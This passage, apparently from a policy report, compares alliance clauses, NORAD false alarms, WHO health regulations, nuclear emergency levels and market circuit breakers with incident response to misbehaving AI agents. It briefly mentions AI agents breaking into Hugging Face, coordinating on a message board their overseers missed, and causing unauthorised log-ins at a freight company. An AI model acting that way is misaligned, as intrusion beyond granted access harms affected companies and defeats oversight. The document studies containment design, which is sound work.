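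The trigger is also loosely defined. Article 6 lists the territories, ships and aircraft that the promise covers, but the treaty does not specify how serious an attack must be or who decides whether one has occurred. In Kaplow's terms, even this clause is closer to a standard than a rule. If the freight company and the developer had signed something similar, the developer would have had to act on Friday night, but it could have met that obligation by sending advice and keeping the logs.

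NATO members had invoked Article 4 nine times by 23 September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. Several of these requests led to extra defences, though not always quickly. Turkey asked for talks on 3 October 2012, after Syrian shells killed five civilians, but did not request Patriot missiles until seven weeks later. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned his allies not to expect too much of consultation, saying that in a sudden emergency "it was more important to take action than to discuss the emergency".

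### The two clauses in use

NATO invoked Article 5 on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. This is the only time it has done so, according to Akarinohon's encyclopaedia entry *NATO Article 5*. The allies made the decision conditional on the attack having come from abroad. After US officials presented their evidence, the allies confirmed the decision in early October and then agreed on eight measures of support.

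The allies could therefore declare their solidarity within a day and take three weeks to establish the facts. The delay did little damage because the United States did not depend on allied forces to protect itself in the meantime. A developer could make a similar promise to the broker, such as agreeing within an hour to pay for repairs if the logs showed that its model had caused the damage. This would be useful, but it wouldn't stop the agent.

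On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Early press reports, citing a US intelligence official, blamed Russia, and so did Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray. UA.News' *An "Air Shield" for Warsaw* (2026) recounts that the investigation also traced the deaths to Ukraine's air defences. Poland considered asking for Article 4 talks, but NATO lists no request for this incident. Waiting a day did little harm, because the explosion was over and the allies could not undo it. If they had retaliated based on the first reports, they would have punished Russia for a missile it had not fired.

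In September 2025, Polish forces shot down Russian drones that had crossed the border overnight, and the government then asked for Article 4 talks, as To Vima's *What NATO's Article 4 Means as Poland Calls for Talks* describes. Nine days later, three armed Russian fighters spent more than ten minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets escorted them out, and NATO's council met at Estonia's request four days after that, according to NATO (2025). In both cases, forces responded immediately under standing arrangements, and governments then consulted about what to do next.

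A pilot can shoot down a drone without knowing who sent it, but needs to know that it is dangerous and what lies beneath it. A government has to know who sent the drone before it accuses another government or retaliates. Similarly, the freight company would need much more evidence to blame the developer publicly than to revoke its agent's credentials.

### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are standing instructions on when armed forces may use force. NATO keeps its rules secret, but *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets*, by the Estonian member of parliament Kross, describes the principles that applied when Russian jets were intercepted in September 2025. NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, directed the interception together with Estonia's command centre. The pilots could identify the intruders, call them by radio, signal to them and escort them away. They could open fire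 without asking permission only if their own lives were in immediate danger.

Any other use of lethal force needed approval from the government that owned the jets, in this case Italy's. Estonia could in theory have ordered the Russian aircraft shot down, but Kross thinks it would have been nearly impossible to coordinate the order with its allies in time. The incidents that UA.News lists were often even shorter. In December 2023, a Russian cruise missile flew 40 km into Poland and left after three minutes, and another in March 2024 stayed for 39 seconds. If governments must approve each shot, a three-minute incursion will in practice end before anyone fires.

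NATO has since moved the decision to engage closer to the pilot. At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn their Baltic air policing mission into an air defence mission. According to *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from the defence newsletter Großwald, the authority to engage now lies with NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who delegates it through Uedem to the pilot. Once someone has identified a threat and checked the danger to people below, the pilot needs no further permission. Governments may still limit this authority by attaching restrictions to their own aircraft. NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones*, which draws on Politico's reporting from before the summit, puts more emphasis on the commander's freedom to move forces and set their readiness.

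The new arrangement may have improved the response without any new equipment. A senior general in NATO's air command said that the change brought no extra staff or material and that the main gain came from better command and common rules, according to Interfax's *В НАТО перешли от патрулирования воздушного пространства к полноценной ПВО*. He helps run the system he praised, and he gave no response times from before and after the change. Still, a pilot who already has permission will plausibly act sooner than one who must wait for a minister.

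Shortly before the summit, the Baltic mission had opened fire for the first time in its 22 years. On 19 May, a drone entered Estonia from Russian airspace at about noon, and a Romanian F-16 shot it down at 12:14. According to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026), the pilots first identified the drone by sight to protect civilians, while Russia was jamming and falsifying satellite navigation signals. The drone was probably from Ukraine, a friendly country, but it still endangered people in Estonia. On 8 June, a French jet shot down another drone over Latvia, and Latvia's defence minister said that NATO's command had made the decision.

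Permission to fire didn't help when three Russian cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026. A Swedish pilot had NATO's authorisation to shoot at one of them but held back because he couldn't confirm the target in bad weather, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026), which cites the Kyiv Post. In the act-first test, K, the one-off loss from a false alarm, would have been enormous if the object had been an airliner. Waiting could also have caused great harm, and it was partly luck that the missiles hurt nobody.

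Officials took two days to establish the facts. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reports that on the first day they counted two missiles and a suspected drone. According to Prompt Media's *NATO trimite o aeronavă AWACS în Polonia* (2026), prosecutors corrected this to three missiles on 22 November, and the council met on the 23rd and agreed to provide a surveillance aircraft. Poland also wants procedures that would allow faster decisions to intercept. Those might help in another case, but this pilot already had that decision and needed a better view of the target. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its on-call engineer full authority to suspend a model but no access to the logs.

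### False alarms of nuclear attack

In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but missiles launched from submarines could arrive much sooner. The military might lose its bombers on the ground, and perhaps its leaders, if it waited too long to respond, but it could start a nuclear war if it acted on a false alarm.

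The military dealt with this through a series of telephone conferences, each with its own participants and purpose.

| Conference | Who took part | What they had to establish | Use up to late 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Command posts of NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles | Whether a launch threatened North America | Routine |
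| Threat assessment | Senior military officers | The nature of a possible threat | Four or five times from October 1979 to June 1980 |
| Missile attack | The president and his senior advisers | Whether and how to respond | Never |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened the first conference, then told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. The senior officers joined only if NORAD's commander saw a possible threat. According to Warrior Maven, an October 1980 Senate report found that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

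The worst false alarm came on 9 November 1979. NORAD was running a test with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow fed into the live warning display. The same attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president.

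The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of a false missile warning by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary. Gates says a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling him. The aide rang again to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so some of the details may be wrong.

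The attack had appeared at three command posts, but this was no stronger evidence than if it had appeared at one, because all three depended on the same computer. The satellites and radars were valuable because they could give correct readings even when the computer was wrong. If the freight company and the developer relied on the same monitoring software, agreement between them would also be weak evidence. The broker's own access records would add much stronger evidence.

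On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Strategic Air Command received a report of two submarine-launched missiles, then one of 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, while the president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. This time NORAD launched no fighters. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off for reasons nobody has fully explained, so even a well-rehearsed procedure did not control everything its participants did.

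The same fault produced another alarm three days later, and crews again started their engines. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the alarm led to the fifth threat assessment conference in about eight months. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same day, records that the military had kept the alarm below that level.

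Two of the earlier conferences involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar misidentified part of an old rocket, which was close to falling out of orbit, as a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Confirming that the missiles existed would not have shown whether they were a threat, because that depended on where they were going.

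These procedures resemble the best policy under the act-first test. A doubtful alarm was enough to justify starting a crew's engines, because the crew could switch them off. Launching a missile, which is irreversible, required a decision by the president. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that false warnings would probably continue, but that the people reading the data would prevent any "irretrievable actions". NORAD moved software development and testing to a separate site, and changed its messages and error checks. The auditors thought that these measures would prevent failures like those of November and June, but that no system could cover every exception.

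The record supports Brown only in part. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officials would have been more nervous. He also thinks defence officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape to admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained at the time of complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare. The officers rejected the false warnings within minutes, but because no Soviet attack ever came, these events did not show whether they would have confirmed a real one in time.

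### How often allies keep their promises

In 1980, the political scientist Alan Sabrosky reported that allies had honoured their commitments in only about 27% of the wars that tested them. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell challenged this figure twenty years later in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*. Sabrosky had largely treated an alliance as a general promise to fight on the same side, whereas they read the treaties to see what each member had promised and in what circumstances. A state that had promised help only against Russia, for example, broke no promise by staying out of its ally's war with Italy. For wars between 1816 and 1944, they found that members had kept their commitments 74.5% of the time.

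*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, extended the analysis to 2003. States honoured their commitments about half the time over the whole period, but the rate fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterwards. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most modern alliances would be of little use in a war.

Historical records of whether allies kept their promises probably understate how reliable alliances are, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 firm ones, the allies would keep their promise 90% of the time, and in 20 shaky ones, they would keep it 20% of the time. If every alliance were tested, allies would keep 76 of the 100 promises on average. But attackers can partly tell which alliances are firm, so they attack 5% of the firm ones and half of the shaky ones. That makes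 four wars involving firm alliances and ten involving shaky ones, and on average the allies keep 5.6 of the 14 promises, or 40%. Historians can observe the 40%, but they have no record of the attacks that firm alliances prevented.

This could also explain some of the fall after 1945, if nuclear weapons made attacks on the firmest alliances especially rare, but we can't tell from this how much of the fall is real. Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction, since states may avoid signing promises they expect to struggle to keep. A high rate of compliance could then reflect cautious drafting more than the treaty's effect on behaviour.

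Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found evidence of such caution in *Careful Commitments*, published in 2015. Democracies were more likely than other states to promise only consultation, and when they promised defence, they were more likely to limit the circumstances in which they would have to fight. The study does not settle whether consultation pacts work better or worse than defence pacts. Simply comparing how often their members went to war would be misleading, because states that sign a consultation pact may face milder threats or trust each other less to begin with.

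Readers will need to interpret AI companies' safety commitments with the same care. A developer that promises to suspend its model within an hour may occasionally fail to do so and still protect people better than one that promises only to consult, which is an easy promise to keep. Attackers might also seek out customers of developers that respond slowly, and the publicly known incidents would then make response agreements seem less useful than they are.

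### Allies, rivals and regulators

NATO's members have a common adversary, and an ally that helps Poland against Russian missiles also helps itself. AI developers, by contrast, may gain when a rival suspends a model. The difference is one of degree, however, because allies with a common enemy can also withhold help. After the missiles landed in November, Poland asked other members to transfer F-35 fighters and reconnaissance equipment. By early December, they had not agreed to any transfers, and diplomats blamed limited stocks and a reluctance to put national forces under NATO command, according to Antena 3's *„Suntem cam la limită*, which draws on Politico. If states with a treaty and a shared enemy hold back equipment, a developer will probably hold back logs unless a contract specifies which ones it must provide.

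A government that reports an incursion to NATO expects help, and NATO cannot fine it. The AI Office, by contrast, can penalise a developer that reports an incident to it, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to an order against Anthropic within about a day. Companies may therefore speak less freely with a regulator on the call than governments can under Article 4. The freight company and the developer could talk to each other first and send the regulator a separate notice by the legal deadline.

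Przewodów is perhaps the closest parallel to a joint AI incident, because a friendly party caused the harm by accident. Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. He may have believed it, but he also had an obvious interest in saying so, as would a developer whose model was suspected of a break-in. Ukraine is not a NATO member, so the treaty had no clause on how Poland and Ukraine should share evidence, just as no contract connects the broker with the developer.

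NATO has started to prepare for disputed incidents of this kind. Antena 3 reports that in September 2026 it set up a group of civilian and military experts with detailed options for responding, including guidance on how members can jointly decide who was responsible. Members would still have to agree on which option to use, but would not have to devise the options during the emergency. AI companies could similarly prepare a short list of containment measures, noting the likely harm to customers from each.

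The missile warning conferences would be easiest to copy inside a single developer, where somebody can give orders and the company owns the monitors, the logs and the off switch. OpenAI's rule of pausing within 30 minutes unless staff can show that an alert is false already follows similar reasoning. Separate companies have no common commander, and the freight company, the developer and the broker would first have to agree whose records to trust. NORAD's officers knew beforehand whose satellites and radars would resolve a disagreement.

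## Disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and mutual aid

A government that discovers a dangerous outbreak is in a similar position to a developer whose model has misbehaved. The government usually has the best evidence, and may lose trade and tourism by sharing it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, cannot order the government to contain the disease. It relies on the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 countries and set out who must report an outbreak, how quickly, and who may declare an international emergency.

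### From the first cases to an international emergency

Doctors and local officials who notice more illness or death than usual report it to higher levels. Each country must be able to assess urgent reports nationally within 48 hours. Its officials use a flow chart, and WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current version. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza requires a report. For anything else, officials answer four questions:

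1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

Officials don't need to know the cause of an outbreak before reporting it. A cluster of severe pneumonia whose cause no laboratory can identify would probably count as serious and unusual, so a government would have to report it before learning whether it spread between people. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international press are enough to answer yes to the fourth question. If officials know too little to complete the flow chart, they should still consult WHO, although no fixed deadline applies.

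WHO can also start the process. When it hears of an outbreak from a newspaper or a charity, it asks the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If the country then refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments.

Declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" takes more discussion. WHO's director-general first consults the affected country. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the director-general can declare an emergency without the country's consent after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The country may present its case to the committee but may not delay the meeting. The committee only advises, and the director-general has no deadline for deciding. An emergency is defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may require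 a coordinated response, so people can easily disagree about whether an event qualifies.

| Step | Time limit | How the decision works |
|---|---|---|
| Country assesses an urgent report | 48 hours | Four questions |
| Country notifies WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Listed disease, or any two yes answers |
| Country answers WHO's request to verify a report | 24 hours | Fixed duty |
| Director-general and country try to agree that an emergency exists | 48 hours | Consultation |
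| Director-general declares an emergency | None | Judgment, after expert advice |
| WHO's emergency recommendations lapse | Three months, unless WHO renews them | Automatic |

In Kaplow's terms, notification is close to a rule and declaration is a standard. Someone has to judge what counts as serious, but two yes answers make notification mandatory. The act-first test may explain why notification and declaration differ. WHO must normally not share a notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. A mistaken report should therefore do little damage, whereas a mistaken declaration could lead governments to close borders.

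Even with a firm deadline, a government's internal steps can delay notification. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials notify WHO within 24 hours of assessment, but only after the health department has signed off. The 24 hours start when the assessment is complete, so a slow assessment would not miss the deadline.

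### Ebola in 2014

Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the director-general declared an emergency on 8 August, more than four months later. The virus had been spreading since December 2013, but health workers had misdiagnosed it for months. More than 11,000 people eventually died.

In its official review, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings from the field, but senior leaders either did not receive these or were not convinced by them, much as OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' message board. Some national authorities denied cases, and others involved in the response used conflicting definitions of a case or would not share data. WHO's leaders also worried about confronting governments and harming their economies. Criticism of WHO's emergency declaration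 over the H1N1 influenza of 2009, which many people thought excessive, had made them more reluctant to declare another.

The worry about economic harm was reasonable. More than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's recommendations and significantly disrupted travel or trade, and very few of them told WHO. The restrictions hurt the affected countries' economies and made it harder for medical staff and supplies to reach them. In the act-first test, other governments raised K, the one-off loss from a false alarm, by breaking the rules. The panel suggested insurance that would pay countries hit by an outbreak, so that reporting one would cost them less, and asked for ways to discourage needless restrictions.

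It also objected that WHO could only declare an emergency or not, and proposed an intermediate alert. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) replied that the director-general already had a milder option. She could have convened the expert committee without declaring an emergency, as she had done nine times over MERS, another viral disease. An intermediate alert might still have helped by making that step more visible, but its absence does not explain why she did not convene the committee before August.

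### Covid-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual cluster of pneumonia in late December 2019. WHO picked up public reports of it on 31 December and the next day asked China to verify them. China provided information on 3 January, about a day later than the regulations allow, and WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

The declaration took longer. The expert committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so consultation delayed the declaration by about eight days.

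The panel was more critical of what came next, when most governments did little until March. It called February "a lost month". By 11 March, when WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, countries had reported 118,000 cases. Waiting had seemed less burdensome to governments than acting under uncertainty. WHO's emergency declaration committed them to very little, because the accompanying recommendations are not binding. Declaring the emergency on 22 January might have changed little if governments had still waited until hospitals began to fill.

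WHO was also careful about evidence, advising countries that the virus might spread between people, which Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response argued that WHO could have told countries to assume this from the start, as they should with any new respiratory pathogen until evidence shows otherwise. This would reverse the burden of proof, as OpenAI's rule of pausing within 30 minutes does for severe alerts.

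The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early and comprehensively did much better than those that waited. But it had picked countries with some of the best and worst death rates, and several of the early movers had rebuilt their emergency systems after SARS in 2003. Speed probably mattered, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of practice and organisation.

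In both outbreaks, notification was faster than declaration, by weeks for Covid-19 and by months for Ebola. This is some evidence for fixed triggers, but the comparison is uneven because declaring an emergency is a harder decision with larger consequences. Both cases are also famous because the response went badly. A director-general who declared emergencies on weaker evidence would have been right about these two, but would also have declared emergencies over some outbreaks that died out unnoticed.

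### What changed in September 2025

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. The director-general can therefore act before the harm occurs, whereas a Californian regulator relying on most of SB 53's categories has to wait for it. The flow chart now explicitly mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how Covid-19 first appeared.

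The time limits in the table did not change. Countries also rejected an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency, similar to the intermediate step the Ebola panel had wanted. They created a committee to help countries carry out the regulations, but it cannot punish anyone. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve them first. Any country that still rejected the amendments when the director-general declared a pandemic emergency would not have accepted that this level of emergency exists.

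### Seven days, one day, seven days

The 7-1-7 target is a better guide to ordinary practice than Ebola or Covid-19, which were exceptional. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day, and complete a first response within another seven. WHO has adopted the target in its general programme of work, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

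*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Most were outbreaks of diseases such as measles, Lassa fever, cholera and Covid-19. Officials reconstructed the dates of detection, notification and response from records and met to agree on what had caused delays.

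| Part of the target | Median time | Share of events that met it | Most common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 6 days | 54% | Health workers did not suspect the disease |
| Notification within 1 day | Same day | 71% | Someone failed to report |
| First response within 7 days | 8 days | 49% | Resources were not quickly available |
| All three | | 27% | |

Notification did best here too, perhaps because a phone call needs no laboratory, vaccine or budget. But a notification rule can't help until somebody notices the outbreak, which in one case took 157 days. OpenAI had the same problem during the week its agents broke into Hugging Face.

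The first response consists of seven tasks, such as sending investigators, starting treatment and setting up a way to coordinate. Confirming the cause in a laboratory is one of the seven, so the target does not require countries to confirm it before they act. In 80% of events, officials began at least one task within a day of notification. Finishing all seven on time was harder, and officials did so in nine of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever but only one of ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. Officials may take a suspected haemorrhagic fever more seriously, and a vaccination campaign needs more staff and supplies.

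If the three parts were independent, about 19% of the 41 events, or seven or eight, would have met all three, but 11 did. Countries that do one part quickly may tend to do the others quickly too, although the sample is small enough that the difference could be chance. The countries chose the events to represent their main risks and because records existed, so these percentages may not apply to outbreaks in general.

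Funding agreed in advance seems to help. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria in which a revolving fund for investigating outbreaks led to faster responses. Investigators could leave without first negotiating a budget, and they were still free to reach their own conclusions.

### When instruments set the emergency class

US nuclear plants have gone further than health authorities in replacing discussion with measurement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to sort emergencies into four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each plant has a list of conditions, called emergency action levels, that put it into one of these classes. Many are instrument readings, such as a radiation level or the loss of electrical power for a set time.

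Once instruments show that the plant has passed an emergency action level, operators have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare the emergency class. They have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. They must call the NRC immediately after that, and within an hour of the declaration.

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. a radiation monitor on a plant's exhaust stack rises above the level for a site area emergency. Engineers calculated that level in advance to correspond to a dose of about 100 millirem at the edge of the site, roughly a third of what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The reading must stay above the level for 15 minutes to trigger a declaration, and the operators use that time to check the instrument and look up the emergency class. At 2:15 the shift manager declares a site area emergency. The plant must notify the state and county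 by 2:30 and the NRC by 3:15.

A dose ten times lower would have made this an alert, and one ten times higher would have made it a general emergency. In a general emergency, the plant would also have recommended steps to protect the public, such as evacuating the nearest residents, and state or local officials would have decided whether to order an evacuation. As with the health regulations, the firm rule covers classification and notification, while the decision to evacuate still depends on judgment.

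The shift manager doesn't need approval from the company's headquarters or lawyers. The dose estimate behind the reading is rough, because the true dose depends on the wind. Operators use the pre-calculated value until they have a better estimate based on the actual weather, and they can change the emergency class later. The manager can also declare any class on judgment alone, in case something happens that no instrument was designed to detect.

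The four classes give operators the intermediate steps that WHO lacked during the Ebola outbreak. An alert brings in extra staff without evacuating a town, so K is small and a manager has little reason to hesitate. But US plants have rarely needed the top two classes, so the evidence that the system would work in a severe accident comes mainly from drills.

### Too late and too much at Fukushima

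On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Japanese law set fixed triggers for declaring a nuclear emergency. At 4:45 p.m. the plant's operator, TEPCO, told the government that it could no longer confirm that water was reaching two reactors, which was one of those triggers. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, declared the emergency at 7:03 p.m. In between, officials spent part of the time explaining the legal basis to him, and he left the discussion to meet other party leaders.

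At 8:50 p.m. the prefecture ordered people within 2 km to leave, without waiting for the national government. The national order, which extended the evacuation to 3 km, came at 9:23, more than four and a half hours after TEPCO's notice. The delay may not have exposed many residents to much radiation, because the largest releases came later. But the reactors were deteriorating faster than officials were making decisions, and a clear trigger had not prevented this because it led to a meeting. A US shift manager can declare an emergency alone, while the Japanese declaration needed the prime minister's approval.

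The government widened the evacuation zone to 10 km early the next morning and to 20 km that evening. Staff had to move patients from hospitals and nursing homes with little preparation. At one hospital and its nursing home, around 50 people died during the evacuation or soon after. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care.

Japan counts more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture as indirect results of the disaster. Officials attribute many of them to the strain of evacuation and long displacement. The figure includes people the tsunami had made homeless, so the evacuation orders did not cause all of these deaths. But Miyagi prefecture, where the earthquake and tsunami directly killed about six times as many people, has only around 900 indirect deaths, which suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused a large share of Fukushima's.

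UN scientists have found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation itself. But the evacuation was one reason the doses were low, so this doesn't prove that everyone should have stayed. A better plan might have moved healthy people quickly and kept frail patients indoors, with staff and supplies, until suitable transport arrived. For those patients, K was loss of life, and sheltering would have allowed time to check how bad the release was.

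Many of the deaths came months or years later, while people were still living in temporary housing. The first decision to evacuate accounts for only some of them. Ending the evacuation was a separate decision, which took years in much of the zone.

Hospitals with elderly patients may rely on an AI model. If its developer had to contain the model, the equivalent of sheltering might be to remove its access to outside systems while leaving it able to answer doctors' questions. Someone would have to design that option beforehand, since nobody could build it in the 15 minutes after an alarm.

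### Agreeing on the terms of help

Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996, a US state whose governor has declared an emergency can ask other states for people and equipment. All 50 states have joined. Unlike NATO's treaty, the compact fixes the terms of help in advance but leaves each state largely free to decide whether to send any.

In lawsuits, the compact treats visiting workers as agents of the requesting state. Neither they nor their home state is liable for what they do in good faith, unless they are reckless, grossly negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct. The requesting state recognises professional licences from the home state, such as a nurse's or engineer's, subject to any limits its governor sets. The home state pays benefits if its workers are injured or killed, and the requesting state repays the other costs unless the home state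 waives them.

Every deployment still needs its own agreement. One state describes what it needs, another offers a particular team with an estimate of the cost, and both sign. The state offering help may hold back whatever it needs to protect its own residents. A state facing a hurricane can decline to send its rescue helicopters without breaking the compact, but if it agrees to send them, it can't then negotiate over who pays if one crashes.

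The compact had its largest test in 2005, when states used it to send about 66,000 people to the Gulf Coast after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, about 46,500 of them from the National Guard. New York had used it to bring in only a few dozen people after the attacks of September 2001. Congress's auditors later found that procedures that worked for small deployments had worked less well at this scale. Responders were sometimes unsure who was responsible for what, and some states waited a long time for repayment.

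The number of people who came shows that states could make thousands of separate decisions under one set of terms, but it doesn't show how many would have come without the compact or how much sooner they arrived because of it. Neighbouring states have strong reasons to help after a hurricane anyway, and the federal government covers much of the cost.

AI companies could copy the method of mutual aid agreements more easily than their terms. The freight company and the developer could agree beforehand on who pays for an unnecessary shutdown and who may see the logs, then decide on each request as it came. But if the party requesting help always paid, the freight company would have to pay the developer for help with damage done by the developer's own model. It would be fairer for the developer to pay at first and recover the money if someone else turned out to be at fault. Protection from lawsuits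 would also be more appropriate for an outside company that lent its engineers than for the company whose model caused the harm.

Another limit of mutual aid is that it works only when some members are safe enough to help, as most states were during Katrina. A flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of deployers at once, and all of them would want the same few specialists.

### Signs and scales

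Health and nuclear officials had most of their terminology in place before the emergencies described here. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that both fields depend on standard categories, whereas harms from AI often have no clear boundaries. Psychological harm may build up gradually among vulnerable users, and a cyberattack may create a biological danger if it disables a laboratory's safety systems. Health and nuclear institutions also had decades to learn from experience, and AI developers may not have that long.

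An agreed severity scale for AI incidents may be less urgent than it sounds. Nuclear regulators have an international scale that runs from 1 to 7. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4, raised it to 5 a week after the tsunami, and settled on 7 after a month. The scale helped explain the accident to the public, but officials could not wait for a settled rating before deciding whether to evacuate, so in the first hours they needed signs they could measure.

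AI agents produce some measurable signs. A company can count log-ins with credentials it never issued, detect scans of its network and notice when a monitor stops working, but it can't convert those signs into expected harm. A nuclear engineer can calculate roughly what radiation dose a stack reading implies at the site boundary, because physicists understand how radioactive material spreads, but fifty strange log-ins might mean a harmless configuration error or the theft of every client's records. Until companies have enough incident records to estimate the difference, fixed readings can justify notices and reversible blocks better than they can justify withdrawing a model. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, avoids the need for a scale of harm by counting as an incident anything that weakens a developer's earlier case that its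 model is safe.

The health regulations offer another way to act without precise measurements. Officials answer a few rough questions and act if any two answers are yes. On the Friday evening of the freight incident, the IT employee could have said that the log-ins were unusual and had reached another company, even without knowing the cause or the damage. Those two yes answers could have obliged her company to phone the developer and the broker that night, in confidence, as governments do with WHO. Under such a rule, the company would have had to call even if the developer might dispute that the event was serious.

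## Measured comparisons: market halts, disclosure deadlines, checklists and exercises

The history of alliances and health authorities seldom shows what difference a rule made, because nobody can repeat an event such as an Ebola outbreak with and without fixed deadlines. A good test would give similar groups the same emergency, with some following a principle agreed beforehand and the rest deciding by discussion. A few studies of stock exchanges, software companies and simulated operating rooms come somewhat closer to this test than the historical cases do.

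### Stopping the stock market

US exchanges have agreed on a "circuit breaker" that stops all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls steeply. If the index drops 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a drop of 13% stops it for another 15. A drop of 20% ends trading for the day. A computer checks the index every second, and the rule applies whatever the cause of the fall, so nobody has to investigate or ask permission before trading stops.

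The breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, including one second after the market opened on 16 March. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time. CME, a Chicago exchange that trades contracts on the index's future value, did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff listened to a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened before each halt, and they stopped trading by hand about a minute after the trigger. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. This is a rare measurement of the delay when a person has to relay a decision, even when staff are already on the call and have nothing to discuss.

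It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The working group found that second-to-second price swings subsided after trading resumed, and that every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that selling pressure eased. Neither finding is disinterested, because exchanges designed the breaker and made up the working group together with large trading firms. Prices might also have settled without a halt, since three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of the trading day, when trading is often turbulent.

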